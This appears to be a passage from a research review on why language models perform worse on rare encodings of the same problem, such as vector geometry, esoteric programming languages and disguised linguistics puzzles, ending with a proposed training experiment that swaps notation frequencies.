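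The 7B model never learned the task, even though it was trained on nearly four times as much text from the same corpus as the 13B model had seen when it learned the task. How much exposure a model needs therefore depends on its size, which may partly explain why small models do badly on unusual encodings. This is also a reason not to assume that the share of relevant training text a 163-million-parameter model needs is the same for models of other sizes.

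The order of the phases was fairly consistent across the nine comparison tasks, which also covered people, films, universities and US states. The researchers asked the 32B model for both the larger and the smaller of two things on each task, for 18 cases in all. In the earliest saved copy of the model, familiarity was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of them. These included eight of the nine cases that asked for the smaller value, where choosing the more familiar name usually gives the wrong answer.

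Finding the same phases in larger models makes the small experiment more believable, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't evidence of cause in the larger models, whose training text they did not change. Even in the small models, evening out coverage of the countries meant choosing different documents, with fewer about American politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar, and this change of subject could have affected the results.

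### Letter puzzles with noise added

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that written reasoning works only on problems close to the training data, and that what looks like reasoning elsewhere is a "mirage". Their evidence comes from DataAlchemy, a program that generates puzzles about strings of letters.

The puzzles mainly use two operations. One is the rot-13 shift, which turns A P P L into N C C Y. The other moves the first letter to the end, so N C C Y becomes C C Y N. A prompt gives a string and the operations to apply, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. The researchers trained models on some puzzles and tested them on others that differed in task, length or format.

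The models did perfectly on puzzles like those in training and failed almost completely on new combinations. In one test, the training puzzles included every pair of operations except two moves in a row. The models then got the intermediate string right but the final answer wrong in 99.99 per cent of cases, even though the training data contained everything needed to solve the puzzles.

Some of the other tests are less fair. In one, models trained only on puzzles with two shifts had to perform a move. They scored zero, but their training data never showed what the symbol for a move meant, so no solver could have done better.

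For the format test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompts. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens. Insertions reduced accuracy the most, and changes to the letters or operations reduced it more than changes elsewhere. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the puzzles, solved all the puzzles when the prompts were clean. With 5 per cent noise, Llama solved 32 per cent and Qwen 10 per cent, and at 30 per cent both solved about 1 per cent or less.

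We can learn little about equivalent encodings from these results, because the changed prompts are not equivalent to the originals. Deleting a letter from A P P L gives a different puzzle. In one published example, deleting an operation turned a two-step puzzle into a one-step puzzle, and the model failed because it wrote too many letters.

Deletions and insertions can also change a string's length. Models trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of three or five letters even without noise, so the format test partly repeats the length test. Putting the operations before the letters instead of after them would have been closer to a change of encoding.

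### The theorem behind the letter puzzles

Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on one example. The discrepancy $\Delta$ is 0 if the training and test problems come from the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common.

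This bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict that the error will grow. Suppose a share $s$ of the training data consists of vector problems like those in the test, and the rest has no overlap with them. Then $\Delta = 1 - s$, and raising $s$ from 0 to 1 per cent lowers the middle term from $2B$ to $1.98B$. But the error can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the theorem would hold whether a model solved every vector problem without having seen any or failed them all after seeing 1 per cent. The argument therefore depends entirely on the experiments.

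### Objections to reasoning from toy models

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke disputes that the DataAlchemy results apply to real reasoning models. Goedecke considers the model, which the post describes as having about 600,000 parameters, far too small to reason. Goedecke also objects that the letter puzzles contain no natural language and only require the solver to apply fixed operations in order, whereas reasoning models try an approach, notice a problem and start again. Finally, Goedecke points out that people also do worse outside their own field, so a model that does worse on unfamiliar problems may still be reasoning.

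The current version of the paper partly addresses the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen, and found much the same pattern at every size.

But the training data was just as narrow for the larger models. Training on only four-letter strings doesn't reward a model for learning to handle five. Llama and Qwen had learned from far more varied text, but the researchers then fine-tuned them for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples in all. That much training on one template could well have taught them to reproduce it rigidly. The zoo and school experiment is less open to this objection, because its failing models had trained on many different calculations and differed from the successful ones only in how many school problems their pretraining data contained.

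### Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar form

If lack of exposure causes a gap, a little extra training on the weaker form should narrow it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the letter puzzles and found that including about 0.015 per cent of the unseen data in fine-tuning was generally enough for a model to learn a new combination of operations quickly.

However, when the new puzzles used familiar letters in an unfamiliar order, fine-tuning helped if the examples closely resembled the test strings but hardly helped once they differed by three edits. Larger models learned the new examples faster but failed in the same way on less similar strings.

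Transfer between notations was also limited in the leaked-question experiment by Yang, Chiang and colleagues. Training on copies of the test questions translated into C helped models with the Python originals much less than training on reworded copies did. The copies included the test's solutions, so even the transfer that did occur was of particular answers as much as of skill.

These results suggest that adding a small set of worked vector problems to post-training might quickly help a model with triangle areas but do little for, say, pyramid volumes. This is a guess, since neither experiment involved geometry.

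### Rewriting web pages in the format of the test

Developers looking for better pretraining data have run larger experiments. They use one language model to rewrite web pages in another style, then pretrain a second model on the result. The rewriting changes the form but keeps the information roughly the same, so these experiments come close to varying only how often each format appears.

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) describes an early version. Mistral 7B rewrote pages from C4 either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The researchers mixed each kind of rewrite with the original pages and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens. The tests were all questions, so the question-and-answer style matched them better.

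The question-and-answer style did give higher averages than the Wikipedia style, 48.4 against 46.7 per cent on eight tests of general understanding and 45.0 against 40.8 per cent on five tests of specialised knowledge. But about three quarters of the 4.2-point difference in specialised knowledge comes from one medical test, PubMedQA. The model trained on Wikipedia-style text scored unusually low on it, at 46.2 per cent, while a model trained on the same rewrites without the original pages scored 59.4 per cent. The low score was therefore probably due to chance in that training run. On MathQA, the mathematics test, the question-and-answer style scored slightly lower than the Wikipedia style.

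The same researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a text. Training on rewrites that matched the style of a collection of text lowered perplexity on that collection. No style was best for every collection, but choosing the best one for each would have lowered perplexity by 16 per cent. This is good evidence that models learn the forms they see, but a model that predicts text in a certain style well may not solve problems well in that style.

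*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a cleaner test of style, which involved no rewriting. The researchers identified existing conversational pages, such as question-and-answer forums and customer support, and varied their share of the pretraining text. The models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Each test prompt included five solved examples, which gave it a back-and-forth form similar to that of the conversational pages.

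| Share of conversational text, per cent | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| 3.67 | 43.2 |
| 10 | 43.5 |
| 20 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 44.1 |

Raising the share almost fourteenfold improved the score by less than one point, and nearly all of that gain came by the time the share reached 20 per cent. Even this small gain may not be due to style, because forums and support pages also cover different subjects from blogs and news. The full *BeyondWeb* recipe, which rewrites pages in many styles, gained 4.9 points over the same web text without rewriting. The researchers measured that gain with a different mix of prompts, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but matching the style of the test seems to account for only a small part of the 4.9 points.

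In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared formats for rewriting training pages under equal conditions. They had a small Gemma 3 model rewrite the same pages in each format, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for each format on 21 billion tokens, half of them from the rewrites. Maths problems with worked solutions gave the highest average score over twelve tests, 15.3 out of 100. The average was 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for lists of frequently asked questions, 14.3 for tutorials, 13.1 for a Wikipedia-style paraphrase and 11.8 for the original pages without rewriting.

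The tests included grade-school maths and questions about tables, so the two best formats each matched some of the test questions. But turning a web page into a maths problem also adds calculations that weren't on the page, so the training data contains more examples of methods as well as of the format. The choice of rewriting model mattered at least as much as the format. Tutorials written by SmolLM2, another small model, gave a score of 15.9, which is 1.6 points higher than Gemma's tutorials. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of Gemma's four formats.

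These studies measured average accuracy on standard tests, not the gap between two encodings of the same problem. A model could improve on both encodings and keep the same gap. Small average gains also don't rule out a large effect on a rare encoding, because standard tests hardly ever use rare encodings.

### From tiny models to deployed ones

The small experiments disagree about how much exposure is enough, whether one counts tokens or shares of the text.

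| Training examples | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| School problems with two operations (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 million tokens, 0.1 per cent | 100 million tokens, 1 per cent |
| School problems of every difficulty (Zhang and colleagues) | not tested | 10 million tokens, 0.1 per cent |
| Country comparisons, seen twice (Chan and colleagues) | 0.1 million tokens, 0.01 per cent | 1 million tokens, 0.1 per cent |

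For a deployed model, it matters a great deal whether learning depends on the share of relevant tokens or their number. One per cent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be 59 billion, and vector geometry is unlikely to make up nearly that much. If models needed that share, they would hardly be able to solve vector problems at all. If 100 million tokens were enough regardless of corpus size, vector geometry would need to make up only about 0.0017 per cent of Olmo 3's text, which is much more plausible.

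The size of the vector gap also fits a gradual effect better than a threshold. Below a threshold, a model should fail almost every problem, as the small models did with schools, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nearly half of the vector problems in one attempt. Its gap looks more like the lasting preference for common countries, where the model had learned the task but was still less accurate on rarer answers.

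Differences in exposure can therefore cause performance gaps between forms of a problem, and in small models, too little exposure can prevent a skill from transferring between forms at all. These experiments don't establish whether exposure caused the 14-point gap in Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody outside Anthropic can test this by adding vector problems to that model's training text and retraining it.

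## Rare programming languages, obscured puzzles and models trained to reason

Outsiders can't retrain a deployed model, but they can run the same test on successive models to see whether the performance gap between common and uncommon versions of a problem shrinks.

All three explanations allow the gap to shrink, but for different reasons. If the gap comes from a lack of exposure, it should close where developers have added training text in the weaker encoding and stay open where they had no reason to add any. If uncommon encodings take more work, a more reliable model should narrow the gap by making fewer slips, but it should still fail several times as often on the uncommon version and need longer reasoning to solve it. If the wording fails to trigger a skill the model already has, the gap should close once models start rewriting problems without being told to.

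### OpenAI's o1 and the common and rare tasks

In an early test of this, the team behind the cipher experiments repeated some of their tests on a preview version of the reasoning model o1 (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*). OpenAI hid this model's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it took, so the researchers could use the token count as a second measure of difficulty.

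One study tested o1 and older models on five pairs of tasks, each with a common and a rare version. The older models did much worse on the rare version of at least some pairs, but o1 did about equally well on both versions of every pair. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent.

Scores that high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but did better with the common shift of 13 when the message was less probable.

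The probability of the answer still mattered. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

On ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs, it used about as many tokens for both versions. The rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks may be harder in themselves, which would explain the extra tokens. Encoding and decoding are the same operation for a shift of 13 but not for a shift of 12, and a model that reads whole words as single tokens may have to spell them out to find their second letters. The sorting result is better evidence for an effect of frequency, because anyone who can sort a list alphabetically only has to reverse it to get the rare version.

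### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Programming languages make a more extreme test, because a program can do the same job in a language that millions of people use or in one that hardly anyone does. For EsoLang-Bench, first published in March 2026 and since revised, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or experiments rather than for practical work:

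- Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of cells, change the number in a cell by one, read or print a character, or repeat a stretch of code.
- Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid, and the program can run across it in any of four directions.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds everything out of functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

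The prompt included documentation for the language, and a solution counted only if it passed all six of a problem's tests. In Python and JavaScript, the top models solved every problem. In the esoteric languages, the best score was nine problems out of 80 (11.2 per cent). GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the errors. In these languages, models solved only problems from the easiest of four groups.

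Adding three solved examples to the prompt barely helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their published scores imply a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 of 2,000 problems solved without examples to 31 with them, across all models and languages. Examples can help more when a language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, including Pyth, which derives from Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent.

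Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a shortage of training text. They counted the public GitHub repositories labeled with each language's name and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

The trouble with this comparison is that the inventors of these languages made them hard to use on purpose. Python can add two numbers in one short line. Brainfuck has no named variables and prints one character at a time, so the program has to read each number digit by digit, add them, and work out the digits of the answer. One working Brainfuck solution to this problem, from a later study, is 24,500 characters long. If a model wrote each character correctly 99.99 per cent of the time and a single slip ruined the program, it would succeed with probability

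$$0.9999^{24{,}500} \approx 0.09.$$

A shorter program would improve the odds, and errors are not independent, but this shows how low the scores could be even for a model trained on a lot of Brainfuck.

In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply to the objection that the gap reflects difficulty rather than scarce training data. They argue that hard problems alone don't push scores down to single digits, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. But the perfect scores in Python had already shown that the problems weren't too hard. The important objection is that the languages are laborious to write in, which the olympiad results don't address.

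Their other arguments are more relevant. They note that models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, but Rust was designed for practical use, so it differs from Brainfuck in difficulty as well as in popularity. They also contrast the sudden drop to zero on their own harder problems with a test of whether models can recognise convex functions, in which scores fell gradually from about 1.0 to 0.2 as the formulas became more deeply nested. However, a fall to 0.2 from nesting alone suggests that length and complexity can lower scores a lot. All-or-nothing scoring also makes a decline look more sudden, since a program that passes five of its six tests gets no credit.

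Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra call the exotic syntax the more important of the two sources of difficulty. They also accept that only a controlled experiment could show that scarcity is the cause.

### The same languages with tools

These models could do better than their March scores. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems to six coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in order, with unlimited testing and up to three submissions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

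The table compares the results, in per cent, with the best score any model achieved in the original study.

| Language | GitHub repositories | Best score, original study | GPT-5.4 agent | Claude Opus 4.6 agent | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 35.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 83.6 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 47.5 |
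| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 48.1 |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting. In the earlier study, it solved at most 11.2 per cent of the problems in any of the four languages. As an agent in the later study, it averaged 99.7 per cent across them. New training text can't explain this improvement, because the model was the same. Whatever it had learned about these languages in training, together with the documentation, was enough to solve nearly all the problems once it had the right tools.

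The repository counts don't predict the scores either. In the original study, models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many repositories, and better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace. The rank correlation between the counts and the best scores is only 0.1. Agents had their lowest average score in Brainfuck, by far the most common of the four languages. The number of labelled repositories is a crude measure of exposure, since one repository can contain a single program or thousands. But the scores seem to track how awkward a language is to write more than how common it is.

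Whitespace, a language written in invisible characters, is the clearest example. In the original study, every model scored zero on it, usually because the reply contained visible characters. Sharma and Chopra considered this consistent with a lack of training data. But three of the six agents later solved every problem. An agent can write a short Python script that prints the required spaces and tabs without typing them itself, so the main obstacle was apparently producing the characters rather than understanding the language.

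### Writing a program that writes the program

In both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents used metaprogramming, which means writing a program that generates another program. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two numbers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated the 24,500-character solution. Python let it name the memory cells and reuse working code, such as the code for printing a number. The prompt had not suggested this approach.

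Sharma and colleagues tested how much the technique mattered by making the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The restriction also took away the agents' command line, so some of the drop may come from losing other tools. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five Brainfuck problems it had solved in the original study with up to five rounds of error messages, so having more chances to test and correct its work must have helped too.

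Python was not essential. When the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

This fits the view that models have the skill but fail to use it. On that view, a better model would turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one without help. But another experiment, with weaker agents, counts against the simplest form of that view. The researchers gave these agents written advice to build a generator, make reusable parts and test them. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the agents solved after getting this advice, and how many they solved with a small library of Python code for common operations, which contained no solutions to the problems.

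| Agent | No help | Written advice | Code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice alone wasn't enough, which suggests that these agents lacked the skill to carry out the method, not just the idea of using it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the method only after someone else had built the difficult parts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly benefited even then. Rewriting a problem in a convenient form is therefore a skill in its own right, and a model can lack it even when told what to do.

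In March, the EsoLang-Bench website still listed tool-using agents as only about twice as accurate as models working from a prompt. By June, the best agent solved almost every problem, though the weakest, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3 per cent. The same six agents were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real faults in Python projects, so models that score alike on ordinary programming can differ enormously on EsoLang-Bench.

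### Puzzles in disguised spelling

A gap can also arise because the common version gives a model an unfair advantage. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new phrases. But a model that has learned Welsh from its training text can translate the phrases in a Welsh puzzle without working out the grammar.

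To prevent this, the researchers replaced the letters of each language according to a fixed scheme, with up to six schemes per puzzle, and removed clues such as the language's name. They had to keep any pattern the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A scheme can swap one pair of vowels for another, but the rule would no longer make sense if the scheme split up a pair. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the puzzles and found that the same steps still solved every one in it.

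The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original puzzles, but no model scored above 0.48 on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 did best. Written reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.44 on the disguised puzzles with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off.

Strange spelling might make the puzzles harder for anyone, so the researchers gave six of the easier ones to 172 people, each of whom saw one puzzle in either its original or its disguised form. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six puzzles, scores fell by 5.8 points for reasoning models and by an average of 8.6 points across all the models. For reasoning models, the difficulty of reading odd spelling could therefore explain the whole gap on the easier puzzles.

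Odd spelling alone probably can't explain the gap on harder puzzles, because the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, which presumably have more training text. Accuracy fell by 59 points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle, and by 57 on an Italian one. Leaked answers don't seem to be the cause either, because scores fell by a similar amount on disguised versions of five puzzles that the competition had not yet published online.

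Tokenization is another possible cause, because disguised words are split into unusual fragments. Splitting the words into single letters instead did not improve the scores of one multilingual model, Aya-23-35B. But that model solved fewer than 9 per cent of the puzzles in every condition, so the result is weak evidence about better models.

The LINGOLY-TOO results therefore suggest that training data affects performance, but in a different way from the shortage that Jawandhia and colleagues suspect in geometry. Exposure to Japanese raises the score on the original puzzle by giving the model a shortcut, and the disguised version measures how well the model does without that shortcut. The disguise changes the spelling of the answer as well as the question, so the two versions are not quite the same problem in different encodings.

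### What the trend favours

Published results on these tests don't cover the newest models. The latest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on LINGOLY-TOO, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on EsoLang-Bench. Their developers have since replaced all four. Sharma and Chopra planned to add new private problems in November 2026. This would help because their existing problems and tests are public, so newer models may have trained on them.

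Some newer models do have scores on ARC-AGI-3, a related test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model set the record in July with 30.2 per cent. By September, ARC Prize listed 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, 72.44 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 35.00 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

So models have become much better at handling unfamiliar material. But ARC-AGI-3 can't measure an accuracy gap, because it has no familiar version to compare with. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games.

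Comparing generations of models is a poor way to find what causes a gap, because a new model usually has different training text, reasons more and makes fewer slips all at once. High scores can also hide a gap, as o1's did until McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder.

The EsoLang-Bench results are more informative because GPT-5.4's score rose while its training stayed the same. They support the view that uncommon encodings take more work and that good models can avoid that work by rewriting the problem. They count against the idea that a shortage of training text in an encoding sets a fixed limit on what a model can do with it. Exposure may still matter indirectly, since the agents succeeded by working in popular languages such as Python, which are both more familiar and more convenient than Brainfuck. The experiment can't separate these two advantages.

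Better reasoning doesn't remove every effect of training data, either. When graph colouring problems reversed the familiar rule but kept the textbook wording, DeepSeek-R1 still often applied the familiar rule. In geometry, there is no sign of a trend yet. The gap between Euclidean and vector problems in GeoRepEval was four points for GPT-5.1 and seven for its successor, GPT-5.2, but with only 158 problems, that difference is well within chance.

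## Why the cause is hard to isolate, and an experiment that would isolate it

Rewriting a geometry problem from prose into vectors changes four things that each affect accuracy. One is exposure, or how often the model saw that encoding in training, since people probably write more geometry in prose than in vectors. The others are the number of steps in the solution, the length of the text in tokens, and the form of the answer. A researcher who changes only the encoding and records only accuracy measures the combined effect of all four.

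The diagram also needs an arrow from step count to exposure, because people tend to write less in notations they find laborious. Step count is then a confounder, because it can lower accuracy directly and also makes the notation rare. Rarity will therefore look like the cause even if it has no effect on accuracy.

### Three encodings give three data points

A simple statistical model puts the two main explanations side by side. For problem $i$, with probability $p$ of a correct answer,

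$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d_i + b\,\log_{10}(\text{exposure}) + c\,(\text{intrinsic cost}).$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The term $d_i$ measures how easy the problem itself is. If exposure matters, $b$ is positive, and every tenfold increase in training text adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the encoding's intrinsic difficulty matters, $c$ is negative.

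If exposure means format frequency, GeoRepEval's 474 test items provide only three data points on the effect of exposure, because all 158 Euclidean items share one value, the coordinate items share another and the vector items share a third. Adding more problems would make the three average scores more precise, but it would not add a fourth data point.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.60, 0.53 and 0.46 on the three encodings. As log-odds these are 0.41, 0.12 and −0.16, so each change of encoding lowers the log-odds by about 0.28. The table shows two ways to fit these scores, both using invented figures and treating all the problems as equally difficult.

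| | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | |
| Invented exposure, millions of tokens | 100 | 10 | 1 | b = 0.283, c = 0 |
| Score predicted from exposure | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | |
| Invented number of steps | 1 | 10 | 19 | b = 0, c = −0.031 |
| Score predicted from steps | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | |

Both fits are perfect to two decimal places. So is any blend of them, such as half of each coefficient.

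Replacing the invented figures with real measurements would be of limited help, because three scores give only two differences and the model has two coefficients to fit to them. Unless the measured exposures and step counts change in exact proportion to each other, some pair of coefficients will fit any three scores perfectly. The only sign of a problem would be an absurd result, such as a negative $b$, which would mean that practice makes models worse.

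### Why controlling for length is not enough

Encoding still mattered for most of the models after Jawandhia and colleagues controlled for prompt length and symbol density. Their regression can estimate the effects of length and density because both vary from one vector problem to the next, but exposure to the vector format is the same for all of them. The variable for encoding therefore captures the combined effect of everything the vector prompts have in common, which could include scarcity in the training text, longer solutions or awkward answers. Adding exposure as another variable wouldn't help, because the encoding determines the exposure and the regression couldn't separate their effects.

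The length of a prompt is also a poor guide to the length of its solution. The vectors 5**i** + 0**j** and 0**i** + 12**j** are short, but a solver may need to compute their cross product. A better control would be the number of steps in a reference solution to each problem, which would vary within each encoding. This would remove some of the effect of the work a solution takes, but not the effects of other factors that vary with exposure, such as the form of the answer.

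### What makes exposure hard to measure

Without the training text of the models in GeoRepEval, researchers have to guess at exposure from proxies, and the usual ones partly measure difficulty. Schools teach vectors late at least partly because teachers consider them harder. The GitHub repository counts that Sharma and Chopra used for programming languages are low for Brainfuck and Shakespeare because hardly anyone wants to write in them. We would therefore expect such proxies to correlate with accuracy even if exposure had no effect.

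Text written by language models is another problem, because a search of the web will miss it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining data open with the word "Okay". Nobody could have guessed that figure from ordinary web pages. A developer could just as easily have a model write millions of vector problems, and outsiders would not know.

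Synthetic text also changes more than how often a format appears. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on web pages rewritten as tables, it scored 18.7 points higher on SQuAD v2, a test of reading comprehension, than with the original pages, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn against confusing generally better data with data that matches the format of a test. A model trained on such rewrites may benefit from both the better data and the matching format.

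Even a complete copy of the corpus doesn't show which passages a model was trained on, or how often. Developers remove some documents and repeat others, so a passage that appears once in the published files may have been used several times or not at all. A count also has to account for when the passage was used, since the effect of early examples can fade.

Low accuracy on an encoding may also cause low exposure to it in training. Developers who train on model-written solutions often keep only those with the right answer, which leaves fewer examples in encodings where models usually fail. Other developers add training examples of whatever a model does badly, which raises exposure where accuracy is low and could hide a real benefit of exposure.

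Finally, exposure can correlate with the right answer, as it did in the country comparisons. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how often a country appears in OLMo 2's corpus and how large it is (both on logarithmic scales).

### Estimating a cause without retraining

Statisticians have methods for estimating causal effects without running an experiment. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) applied them to 32 models of an older type, including BERT, that fill in a missing word. It examined, among other things, whether a model tends to answer with the name that most often appears in the same sentence as the subject. Such a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together.

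The researchers began by drawing a causal diagram of everything they thought could influence the word counts or the model's answers. The diagram told them which variables to hold constant. They then used a standard formula, called backdoor adjustment:

$$P(Y\mid do(X)) = \sum_{z} P(Y\mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Here $do(X)$ means that the researcher sets $X$ instead of observing the value it already has, and $Z$ stands for the confounders. In practice, the researcher groups the cases by their value of $Z$, measures how $Y$ depends on $X$ within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its size.

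To make the comparisons close, they paired the two terms that appear most often with each subject. In the training text, the web browser Safari appears in the same sentence as Apple 269 times and as Google 256 times, so Apple ranks first by a small margin. They also wrote sentences to ask about something else, such as which company Safari was sold to. A model that still answers "Apple" may be ignoring the question.

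The base version of BERT was 18.5 percentage points more likely to give an answer when that answer was the word that appeared most often with the subject, 12.4 points more likely when it was the word that appeared most often with the question's phrasing, and 3.0 points more likely when the training text contained an exactly matching sentence. The order was different for a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves, where the phrasing had an effect of 16.6 points and the subject only 5.8. Models with random weights showed almost no effect from the subject, so that effect seems to come from training.

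These estimates are biased if a variable missing from the diagram affects both the counts and the answers, and no test on the same data can rule this out. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this. They left for later a sensitivity analysis, which would work out how strong such a variable would have to be to overturn the result. They also had to train their own RoBERTa, because they needed the training text and the original model's was not public.

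Even with a perfect diagram, the method can't isolate the cause in GeoRepEval's results. The formula requires cases with both high and low exposure within each group. If $Z$ is the number of steps, researchers need 19-step problems in both common and rare encodings. Where long solutions occur only in vector form, they have no matches in other forms. Elazar and colleagues could find matches because they had many facts whose counts varied.

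### Swapping the frequencies of two invented notations

Researchers can isolate the effect of training exposure by controlling it. Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small programming language with syntax as complex as that of a familiar one, then varying how much of it models see in training. The same approach suits geometry, with the added step of swapping which notation is common in the training data.

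The experiment would use two invented notations for vectors. Notation A writes 5**i** + 0**j** as "5 lum 0 rad", and notation B writes it as "5 fep 0 gol". Each invented word is a single token, so every problem has the same length in both notations, and its solution has the same steps. A program would generate the problems from dependency graphs like those behind the zoo and school stories. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) measures how many operations a problem needs by the number of connections in such a graph, which makes the number of operations easy to fix in advance. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses synthetic arithmetic for a similar reason, changing how often expressions of each length occur while the task, tokenizer, model and training procedure stay the same.

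The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Build two corpora from the same ordinary text. Corpus 1 adds 100 million tokens of worked problems in notation A and 1 million in notation B. Corpus 2 swaps the amounts.
2. Train models of several sizes on each corpus, say with 160 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and repeat each run from different random starting points.
3. Give every model the same 1,000 new problems in both notations, with the same answer format.
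4. Post-train a copy of each model on geometry in ordinary prose, with neither invented notation, and test it again.

The swap guards against a mistake in the design. Suppose that notation B turns out to be slightly harder after all, perhaps because "fep" resembles some other word. Write $h$ for that hidden disadvantage and $r$ for the ratio of the two frequencies, here 100. The gap in log-odds between A and B is

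$$g_1 = b\log_{10} r + h \quad\text{in corpus 1}, \qquad g_2 = -b\log_{10} r + h \quad\text{in corpus 2}.$$

Half the difference between the gaps is the effect of exposure, and half their sum is notation B's hidden disadvantage. If the gaps were 0.67 and −0.47, exposure would account for 0.57 and the disadvantage for 0.10. With a single corpus, all 0.67 would have looked like an effect of exposure.

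However, comparing two notations that require the same number of steps can't show how much the number of steps affects performance. To measure that, the experiment needs another pair of notations that are equally common in training, with problems in one taking 18 more steps to solve than in the other.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each explanation predicts. The figures are invented. They use the coefficients that fitted Claude Haiku 4.5's scores and assume that post-training doubles the odds of success.

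| Explanation | Common and rare notation, equal cost | The same pair after post-training in prose | Short and long notation, equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
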